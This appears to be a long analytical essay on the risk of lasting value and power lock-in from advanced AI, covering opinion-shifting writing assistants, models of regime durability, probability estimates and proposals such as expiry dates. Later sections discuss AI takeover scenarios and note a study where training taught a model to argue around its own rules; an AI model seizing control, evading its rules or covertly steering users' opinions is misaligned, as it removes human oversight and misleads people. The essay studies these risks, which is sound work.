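Writing with AI can also change what people think afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. A survey straight after the task found that the attitudes of those who used the assistant had moved towards its position. The suggestions had a stronger effect than a fixed list of arguments (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). *Reactive Writers*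 (Bhat 2026) may explain why people don't resist. Based on 19 interviews and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, it concludes that writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and did not notice the AI's influence.

In practice, people may edit AI-written text very little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs meant to express their own political opinions. They could change anything that didn't reflect their view, but edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs.

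A model can change an opinion while rewriting it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares texts written by people with GPT-5.6 Luna's rewrites of them. Of the texts that opposed gun control, 20.8 per cent supported it after rewriting, while 0.55 per cent of the supporting texts became opposed. If a debate were evenly split and everyone posted the model's version, about 60 per cent of posts would support gun control, although nobody had changed their mind. On the death penalty, most of the changes were from support to opposition. Readers might then misjudge what other people think, and later models could learn from the altered posts.

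### Would the loss of variety last?

Less variety leads to lasting lock-in only if people can't or won't return to other views. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study this step mathematically for writing style. In their model, a writer's style eventually settles at

$$(1-c)\,r + c\,q$$

where *r* is the style the writer prefers, *q* is the AI's style, and *c* measures how strongly the writer conforms to it.

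Suppose one writer uses the first person in 10 per cent of sentences and another in 50 per cent, while the AI uses it in 20 per cent. If *c* is 0.6 for both, they end up at 16 and 32 per cent. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 16 and stays there. Retraining the AI on their writing would change the style they both move towards, but not the gap. The gap disappears only if *c* reaches 1.

The model assumes that *r* never changes, so writers in the model who stop using the AI return to their own styles. But people who have written with AI since childhood might never develop a separate preference to return to. Beliefs could work the same way, though Thejaswi and colleagues make no claim about them.

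#### Competing and personalised models

Competition between AI companies would preserve more variety if their models differed. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) finds large differences in how six models handle questions about public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra and two others amplified the user's opinion, and Grok 4.6 tended to override it with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no conclusion in almost 90 per cent of their responses. Models' creative ideas seem more alike. In *IDEAFix* (2026), telling models to be original made individual ideas more unusual, but models from different companies still produced similar ideas.

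Personalising models does more to protect variety than accuracy. Thejaswi and colleagues show that personalised models can keep people's styles distinct, but a model that adapts to one person may also keep agreeing with that person. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

#### New evidence and deliberate disagreement

New evidence corrects beliefs more effectively in real life than in Qiu and colleagues' model, where the weights stay above the threshold whatever happens. If a chatbot predicts that a factory will close and the factory stays open, people can see the mistake and trust the chatbot less. Moral and religious beliefs can rarely be tested so clearly, so they may be more at risk.

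People also have to keep producing new evidence. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a theory that AI could reduce shared knowledge by discouraging this work. For example, a doctor who works through a difficult case also adds a little to what medicine knows. If AI supplies the diagnosis, the doctor may stop making that effort, and shared knowledge declines. In this theory, shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their own effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

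Developers could reduce double counting by tracking where claims come from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models eight reports that only repeated earlier evidence. After ordinary training on the task, these reports typically changed the models' odds by a factor of about three. Training the models to ignore copies reduced the change, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 89 to 91 per cent. But the prompts labelled the copies, and most text on the internet has no such labels.

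Users can ask for objections or look for examples that would prove them wrong. The random sequences in Batista and Griffiths' experiment supplied such examples without anyone asking for them. Warnings help less. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images with advice from a system that was wrong about one type of image. In a later phase, people misclassified 24 per cent of that type if they had received the advice without a warning, 15 per cent if they had been warned, and 6 per cent if they had never received the advice.

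Like a small supply of the losing colour in Pólya's urn, a few contrarians might take far too long to undo an early lead.

#### Earlier mass media

Broadcasting also made culture more uniform, but part of that effect was temporary. In the 1970s, three networks attracted about 90 per cent of America's prime-time television audience. Cable and the internet later broke up that audience, partly because companies could make money by serving tastes the networks had ignored. National broadcasting also helped standard languages displace regional ones. This has been harder to reverse, because a language survives only if enough people keep speaking it to their children.

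AI companies have a similar reason to serve neglected tastes. But AI also helps people write their own letters, essays and arguments, whereas television mostly affected what they watched. If most people come to rely on AI to write, fewer may be able to write something different without it.

### How to tell a temporary dip from lock-in

A temporary fall in diversity looks the same at first as a lasting one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure whether diversity recovers and whether people still respond to evidence.

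| What to measure | Sign of a temporary dip | Sign of lasting lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Variety after people stop using AI | It returns to the level of people who never used it | It stays low for years |
| Response to the same contrary evidence | Users change their minds as much as non-users | Users barely change their minds |
| Confidence and accuracy | They rise or fall together | Confidence rises but accuracy does not |
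| A change in users' opinions, followed through the next model and back to users | It shrinks with each cycle | It grows with each cycle |
| Minority opinions | Some people still hold and teach them | Hardly anyone can explain or defend them |

The fourth measurement would test Qiu and colleagues' threshold most directly, because the product is below 1 if the change shrinks in each cycle. It would require data from several generations of a model. For the first measurement, the longest follow-up in the experiments above is the one-month survey of 61 students.

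AI companies could run much better tests by giving random groups of users different versions of a chatbot and following them for years. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. But it will become harder to find comparison groups of people whom language models haven't influenced. Over a billion people already use the models each week, and people who avoid them still read text the models write.

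## How likely lasting lock-in is

AI could make lock-in possible without making it likely. In the Forethought analysis, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that extremely stable institutions are feasible, and discuss only briefly whether anyone will build them. They mention futures in which such institutions would make little difference. Humanity might die out within a million years, evolutionary competition might favour whoever reproduces fastest, whatever values people start with, or moral reflection might lead every society to the same conclusions. They think someone could reasonably argue that any of these is probable.

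### Would anyone try?

Many powerful people have wanted lasting control. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points to the long history of purges. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics.

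These examples are better evidence that people will try to lock in their values than that they will succeed. Mary reigned for only five years, and her restoration of Catholicism ended soon after her death. Pol Pot, another of MacAskill's examples, tried to abolish religion in Cambodia, but a Vietnamese invasion removed him from power after less than four years.

People who are not tyrants may also want to make some things permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that libertarians might seek very long-lasting protection for individual freedom, and that many groups would agree to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. They think a society with AGI might be rich enough to pay for such measures while everyone lived very well, and they consider disagreement a much larger obstacle than cost. But AI could help with disagreement too, because rival powers could jointly design AI systems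 that aim for a compromise and give those systems the military strength to enforce it.

### A small chance every year

Their most general argument for lock-in doesn't depend on who holds power. If society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance *p*, the probability that this happens within *n* years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

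If the annual probability is 0.1 per cent, the cumulative probability is about 10 per cent after a century, 63 per cent after a thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent after ten thousand.

The argument assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly. If it began at 0.1 per cent and fell by a fiftieth every year, the chance of ever entering a stable state would be only about 5 per cent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that such a fall would itself be a sign of stability. If nobody could ever again establish a world dictatorship, for example, something would have to be preventing it.

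This answer saves the argument but weakens its conclusion. A permanent dictatorship and a world permanently safe from dictatorship would both count as stable, and the argument gives no reason to expect one more than the other, or to expect stability this century rather than in 50,000 years.

A second assumption is that society can't leave a stable state. If society had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a stable state and, once in one, a 0.01 per cent chance each year of leaving, it would spend 91 per cent of its time in stable states in the long run. Each would last 10,000 years on average, but none would last forever.

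### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill argues that lock-in could come sooner because rulers could use a short period of safety to prepare a longer one, as in his example of a government whose secure terms keep doubling. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that it could happen gradually, without anyone starting with a long-term plan. He thinks the process could probably begin now, even though the technology for permanent rule doesn't exist yet.

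The table shows a government's chance of survival if it has a 10 per cent risk of failing in its first ten-year term and each term is twice as long as the last.

| Risk of failure | Survives 5 terms (310 years) | Survives 17 terms (1.3 million years) | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at about 1% a year | 4% | Practically zero | Zero |
| Stays at 10% a term | 59% | 17% | Zero |
| Halves each term | 82% | 81% | 81% |

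The second row already rests on an optimistic assumption, because a constant risk per term means that the risk per year halves from one term to the next. In the third row, it falls by three-quarters. The risks for all the terms then add up to only 20 percentage points, so the government will probably survive all of them.

A regime's chance of lasting forever depends less on a low initial risk of losing power than on whether that risk keeps falling. In Sandberg's data on dictators, the average ruler had a yearly risk of losing power of about 6 per cent, or 46 per cent over ten years. A regime that started with that ten-year risk and halved it every decade would still have about a one-in-three chance of lasting forever.

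Past rulers rarely achieved lasting lock-in. The states that Arbesman and Scheffer's team studied didn't become safer as they aged, even though they had many generations to strengthen their position. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on AI giving rulers methods that earlier rulers lacked, such as security forces that never rebel.

He also assumes that rulers will keep wanting power, since it helps them promote whatever else they value. Jacob Watts, a commenter on MacAskill's post, points out that this treats their motivations as fixed. Even if nobody could overthrow a regime, it would last no more than about 10,000 years on average if its rulers had a one in 10,000 chance each year of choosing to give up control.

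### Would the effects wash out?

Another objection is that the effects of present events fade, or "wash out", over very long periods. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this objection mathematically in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how it could affect the far future.

For an action to have a lasting effect, the state it produces must last, and so must the state that would have existed without it. Saving a constitution from abolition makes little difference to the distant future if later generations would have restored it anyway. Tarsney combines both conditions in a single quantity, *r*, the yearly rate of events that make the original action irrelevant. The chance that its effect remains after *t* years is

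$$e^{-rt}$$

He then compares two ways of spending $1 million. One pays for public health programmes that provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by a deliberately cautious 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. If people stay on Earth and together enjoy 6 billion years' worth of healthy life every year, the second option gains

$$6\times10^{9}\times 2\times10^{-14}=0.00012$$

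healthy years for each year that its effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, so *r* must be below about 0.000000012 a year.

The limit on *r* is much higher if people settle other star systems. Tarsney assumes that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Longer-lasting effects are then worth far more, and *r* only has to be below about 0.000135, or one such event every 7,400 years. Less cautious assumptions raise the limit even more, without any settlement of other stars. If the $1 million improved humanity's chances by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as today, *r* could be as high as 0.006.

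Tarsney doesn't settle on a value for *r*. In his example, he is reasonably confident that it is below 1 per cent a year, but he can't rule out a rate so low that it would hardly matter over trillions of years. Whether effects wash out therefore depends mostly on an unknown rate.

The model also applies to political systems. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 0.01 per cent chance of ending each year, while a free world has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship. The combined rate is 0.11 per cent a year, so the effect of preventing a dictatorship today halves about every 630 years. If the dictatorship could never end, the halving time would rise only to 693 years, because the free world would still have a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. In this example, preventing a permanent dictatorship only postpones it, unless that yearly chance also falls.

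MacAskill replies that the main causes of past change, such as the deaths of rulers and disruptive inventions, may soon disappear, which would make *r* much smaller than history suggests. He also argues that many of his opponents are inconsistent, because they think nearly all long-term effects fade but make an exception for a takeover by misaligned AI. After such a takeover, AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run must believe they can predict which of two civilisations would be better. It is hard to see why they could do this for a human civilisation and an AI one, but not for a world led by the United States and one led by China.

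The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't apply to a sceptic who also refuses to predict the long-term effects of an AI takeover. Lock-in could be likely even if nobody can tell which actions today would improve the outcome. Tarsney separates these problems and thinks a lack of knowledge is a more plausible obstacle than a lack of power.

### Published estimates

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. His estimate could then mean a one-third chance that this century settles which it will be and a two-thirds chance that the odds stay the same. But it could also mean that events this century are certain to move the chance of the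 good outcome from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent, so it doesn't necessarily imply a one-third chance of lock-in.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives a more specific estimate. It puts the probability that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem.

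Most of that 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it. People disagree about this ranking. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, reports in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that some people worry mostly about a company leader taking over the world and others about a head of state. Hadshar warns readers not to treat the profile as a consensus view.

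The 23 per cent applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. If the chance of superintelligence is 80 per cent and the chance of then solving alignment is 50 per cent, both conditions would hold in 40 per cent of cases, and these routes would add only about 9 percentage points to the overall probability. Failed alignment might also produce lock-in, but with AI systems in control instead of people.

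The largest relevant survey covered a much shorter period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, the experts gave an 18 per cent chance that AI-driven centralisation of power would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The 95 per cent range for that average was 12 to 25 per cent. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average fell to 11 per cent.

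The 18 per cent figure covers more than lock-in. The survey counted "authoritarian lock-in" as a catastrophe, but also more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Its definition of centralised power included unfairly distributed benefits and rising inequality, so experts may have had quite different events in mind. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that concentrated power doesn't by itself mean that people are permanently disempowered.

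The survey's estimates as a whole also look high. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe within five years, and the other six more than 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least about 89 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

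Some individual estimates are far higher. The LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a more than 50 per cent chance that society is heading for stable autocracy by default, though its author expects to be wrong in specific ways.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Does it have to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | World totalitarian government within a thousand years | 5% | Yes, at least a thousand years |
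| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | About 10% | No |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future, given superintelligence and solved alignment | About 23% | Yes, in effect |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from centralised power by 2030 | 18%, or 11% with precautions | No |
| *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy | More than 50% | Yes |

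These estimates can't be averaged, because they concern different events over different periods.

### How people arrive at the numbers

The 23 per cent estimate combines gut feelings about the final answer with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a question into parts can expose contradictions and show where people disagree, but it doesn't add evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges for the results.

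When an estimate depends on a long chain of conditions, small differences in the probability of each step can greatly change the total. Suppose lock-in requires five steps: companies build AGI, progress becomes explosive, one group gains a decisive lead, that group tries to entrench itself, and it succeeds. If each step has a 90 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of lock-in is 59 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the total falls to 33 per cent, and at 60 per cent each it falls to 8 per cent. Few people could explain why they gave a step such as "one group gains a decisive lead" 80 per cent rather than 60.

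Breaking the question into steps can also make the estimate too low. People may give each step a moderate probability without accounting for how much more likely it becomes once the earlier steps have happened. For instance, a group that has just won a decisive lead would find it much easier to entrench itself. People can also overlook routes that skip a step, such as a regime entrenching itself without any explosion in AI progress.

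Adding up the probabilities of separate routes creates the opposite problem, because counting the same future under two routes makes the total too high. For example, an elected leader might seize power with a company's help and then turn the country into an autocracy that overtakes its rivals. This future could be counted under both of the two largest routes.

There is little outside evidence for checking estimates of how likely lock-in is. No society has developed superintelligence, so there is no record of how often power became concentrated afterwards. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that researchers could use to learn how accurate such predictions are. A single probability is also hard to refute, because if nobody seizes control of the future, that will be consistent with both an estimate of 23 per cent and one of 2 per cent.

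### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and most of the recent ones were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of developments. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

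Todd's figures for AI's abilities at the end of 2026 also turned out to be too cautious. Many people had accused him of believing company leaders' hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own team's scenario of very rapid progress. In February they found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At that pace, a development they had expected after two years would take two years and eight months, which is a modest error for such a bold forecast.

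The record mainly affects the first step in the chain, the arrival of AGI. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. If the true chance by 2045 were 95 per cent, a 10 per cent estimate of lock-in by then would rise only to about 12 per cent if the other steps stayed the same. But faster progress could also change those steps, by leaving governments less time to prepare or by alarming them into acting earlier.

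Someone who predicts AI's abilities well may be no better than others at predicting what governments will do with them. The superforecasters' results suggest that skill at predicting what governments will do doesn't transfer easily to predicting AI's abilities either. Progress in AI follows measurable trends in computing power and test scores, and forecasters learn within months whether they were right. A coup, however, depends on the decisions of a few people who may hide their plans, and on opponents who may change their behaviour because of the forecast.

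Experts have a poor record of forecasting politics. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by the deep disagreement among respected analysts about the course of the Cold War. Tetlock later found that experts' predictions were less accurate for events further ahead, and only somewhat better than chance at about five years.

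AI might improve these forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well AI systems handle conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The most useful questions about lock-in are also conditional, and many concern events much further in the future.

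Forecasters could start with questions they can check within a few years, such as whether an autocracy will take the lead in AI or whether a major army will come to depend on a single company's systems. Accurate forecasts would make estimates of the early steps toward lock-in more credible, but they would not test the last step, in which a regime keeps its power for thousands of years.

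## When lasting change would be good, and how to keep choices open

In March 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead. In 1949 West Germany adopted a constitution that forbids lawmakers to remove its principles of human dignity and democracy by amendment. Both provisions were meant to stop later voters from changing something, but few people today would judge them alike. How worrying lock-in is depends on what would last, who would choose it and how likely it is.

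### When a rule should be permanent

The main reason to keep rules changeable is that people have often been confident and wrong. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes MacAskill's example of Aristotle, who devoted his life to moral questions and still defended slavery. But later generations can make mistakes too. A majority might take away a minority's rights, including the right to vote, which the minority would need to win the others back. If a ban on engineered plagues lapsed even once, billions of people might die.

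A simple calculation shows how these reasons compete. Let *p* be the chance that a rule is right, *c* the chance that later generations would correct it if it were wrong, and *b* the chance that they would mistakenly abandon it if it were right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, making the rule permanent is better when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c}{b}$$

If *c* is 80 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, lawmakers should make the rule permanent only if they are more than 94 per cent sure that it is good. If losing a good rule would be ten times as bad as keeping a bad one, they need to be only 62 per cent sure. This is why a ban on weapons that could end civilisation is a better candidate for permanence than a law about property or marriage. However, the supporters of the Corwin Amendment could have used the same formula with their own value of *p*, and the formula doesn't test whether that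 value is too high.

Existing bans are less permanent than they look. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no end date, but any member can leave on three months' notice, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. AI could enforce such a ban far more reliably, but it would also enforce any mistakes in the wording, such as a definition of "weapon" that covered vaccine research.

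### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill accepts some kinds of lock-in. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should try to make the lasting values open-minded and "morally exploratory". This leads to what he calls the lock-in paradox, in which society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His examples include free speech and international limits on any single country's population, which he compares to laws against monopolies.

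Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a body strong enough to stop nations from competing could itself lock in values. He expects competition to make values more alike eventually, but thinks central regulators would do it much faster. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

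A cap on population, for example, would need someone to count people, turn migrants away and punish countries that grew too large. It would also restrict migration to the most popular destinations first, whereas MacAskill favours fairly free migration, partly because where people choose to live is evidence about which societies are better. By contrast, many separate courts can protect free speech, and a government that protects it gains no new power over its rivals. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against rules that need a powerful enforcer, but much weaker against rules that mainly limit the powerful.

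Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. On this view, a plurality of values requires institutions to sustain it, but not constant war between states.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. They call this the long reflection. Ord suggested that it might take centuries or more. MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also quotes him mentioning a million years.

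Stocker's main objection is that the long reflection might require people to make some of the decisions it is supposed to examine first. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and reasoning well enough to settle ethics might require people to enhance their own minds.

He also doubts that the agreement would last. Whoever broke it and settled the galaxy first might gain enormously, and anyone who expected others to break it would have a reason to act first. For the agreement to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the total risk of a breach would have to stay below about one in 14,000 a year. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent a breach.

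Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that small choices about work, families and technology routinely add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. He argues that a long reflection would need a world government to prevent such changes for centuries, and that people would grow used to a society that never changed. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever.

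Faster reflection might avoid some of these problems. Stocker mentions estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10<sup>36</sup> computations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> every second, a million times as many. But someone would have to build and control the computer, and philosophy may not be the kind of problem that more computing power can solve. Stocker adds that some good ways of life may be incompatible. For example, no amount of thinking would let a city fully combine the broad political participation Athens gave its citizens with the military discipline Sparta demanded.

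A narrower version would forbid only actions that are physically impossible to undo, such as launching self-copying probes towards other stars. This would need far less control over ordinary life, but it would also protect less, because a society that never left Earth could still drift into values it would never reconsider.

#### Viatopia or liberalism

MacAskill now defends a broader idea, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls "viatopia": a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to become nearly so, even if nobody yet knows what the ideal would look like. The long reflection would be one version. He rejects detailed utopias because earlier ones now look terrible, but he also thinks that solving problems one at a time will not work when superintelligence creates many at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, a very low risk of catastrophe, open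 options and debates that better arguments tend to win. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so the lock-in paradox applies here too.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that such a plan is necessary. They want to keep markets and democracy indefinitely, and they fear that both viatopia and the long reflection would become illiberal in practice. They compare longtermists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society but wrongly predicted that these would end in crisis. Wages rose, and democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Nobody could have planned these solutions. Goldstein and Salib argue that even a planner with advanced AI would lack information that markets reveal, because people often discover what they want only when they face prices and choose.

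Goldstein and Salib's comparison has a weakness. Industrial workers had leverage because employers and governments needed them. If AI removes that leverage, the pressures that helped produce welfare states may not return. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may have to change radically, for example to stop someone from creating millions of AI voters. Their proposal is itself a kind of lock-in, but it locks in procedures that let people correct mistakes rather than a particular result.

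### Does it matter who holds power?

If anyone with enough time, information and good advice would come to hold the same values, it would matter much less who controlled the future, since even a dictator would eventually discover what was good and pursue it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts held this view.

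Moorhouse and MacAskill think such convergence is unlikely. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide which goals to pursue. Someone who values only pleasure might want a life of unbroken bliss, while someone who values getting what one wants might see that life as almost empty. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same place are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

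Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance. Many groups won their rights by protesting and striking, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't do either. Future digital minds may not complain if their makers design them to enjoy serving.

The Forethought essay's central argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Better AI advice doesn't solve this, because people can choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now. Greater wealth may not help much either. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return,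 but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

How serious this is depends on how much a good future requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a small disagreement could mean losing nearly all of it. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and prosperous world would already achieve most of what matters needs much less agreement, but still has to explain why a dictator would provide such a world.

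#### Compromise between different values

Two groups with different values could both do well. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, most people want a comfortable, familiar society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, each group would get almost everything it wanted. A similar bargain might be possible between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and those who hope for very different successors. Moorhouse describes this dispute in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

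Bargains like this are harder between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. Threats are another risk. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover pays. If people carried out even a few such threats on a large scale, the harm could outweigh much of the good. Still, thinking about compromise made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

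People with different values can compromise only if they each have something to bargain with. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the best moral view. If 25 people chosen at random ruled the world, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance that any of them held it. If a million people shared power, about 1,000 of them would hold that view. This is an argument for spreading power widely even if most people's values are no better than a typical ruler's.

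#### Could concentrated control make the world safer?

80,000 Hours sets out the case that a single ruler might reduce some dangers. On this argument, an AI developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, a world under one power would have no wars between great powers, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. A ruler who could never lose power would also have less reason to silence or torture opponents, and AI might produce enough wealth for everyone to live well.

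80,000 Hours replies that regulation, treaties and better technical safeguards could reduce the same risks without a dictatorship. The struggle to become the single ruler could also make war and carelessness more likely, since everyone else would have so much to lose. People would have to survive that struggle before seeing the benefits, and would then depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill.

There are reasons to expect little good from someone who seizes power. The people most willing to do so may be unusually selfish or cruel, and a secure ruler faces no penalty for breaking promises. 80,000 Hours accepts that a reluctant, well-meaning leader might take control to stop a reckless race, but doesn't find this a very convincing counterargument.

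### Would a human dictator be worse than an AI one?

If alignment fails, AI systems rather than people might take control. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that this would be less bad than a takeover by a person. He starts by noting that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness.

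But only some AI systems or people would try to seize power, so those are the ones to compare. Suppose that values follow a bell curve, where higher scores are better. People score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems score 1 on average, but their standard deviation is 3 because people know much less about AI systems' values. If only those below −2 seize power, the humans who do so score −2.4 on average and the AI systems −3.6. An AI dictator could therefore be worse than a human one even if AI systems have better values on average.

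Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether a system takes over depends largely on whether it accepts human control, and its makers could fail to teach it to accept control but still give it decent goals. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI to want revenge, enjoy cruelty, or make disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats.

His own strongest counterargument is that if developers train future systems mostly by rewarding them for finishing tasks in automated environments, the systems may care more about efficiency than kindness, and might fill the future with things that people find worthless. Later experiments make this worry more serious. In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, for example, training that rewarded harmful answers taught a model to argue its way around its own rules.

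A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalls that several people had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side has evidence about an AI system that has seized power. The disagreement matters for policy because strict human control over AI reduces the risk of AI takeover but could increase the risk of human takeover if very few humans are in control.

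### Expiry dates

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a set time, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". If AI made society change ten times as fast, 20 years would bring two centuries' worth of change, so MacAskill also suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing.

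MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and these came into force four years later. The time limit helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks the same approach would suit a joint AGI project, the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

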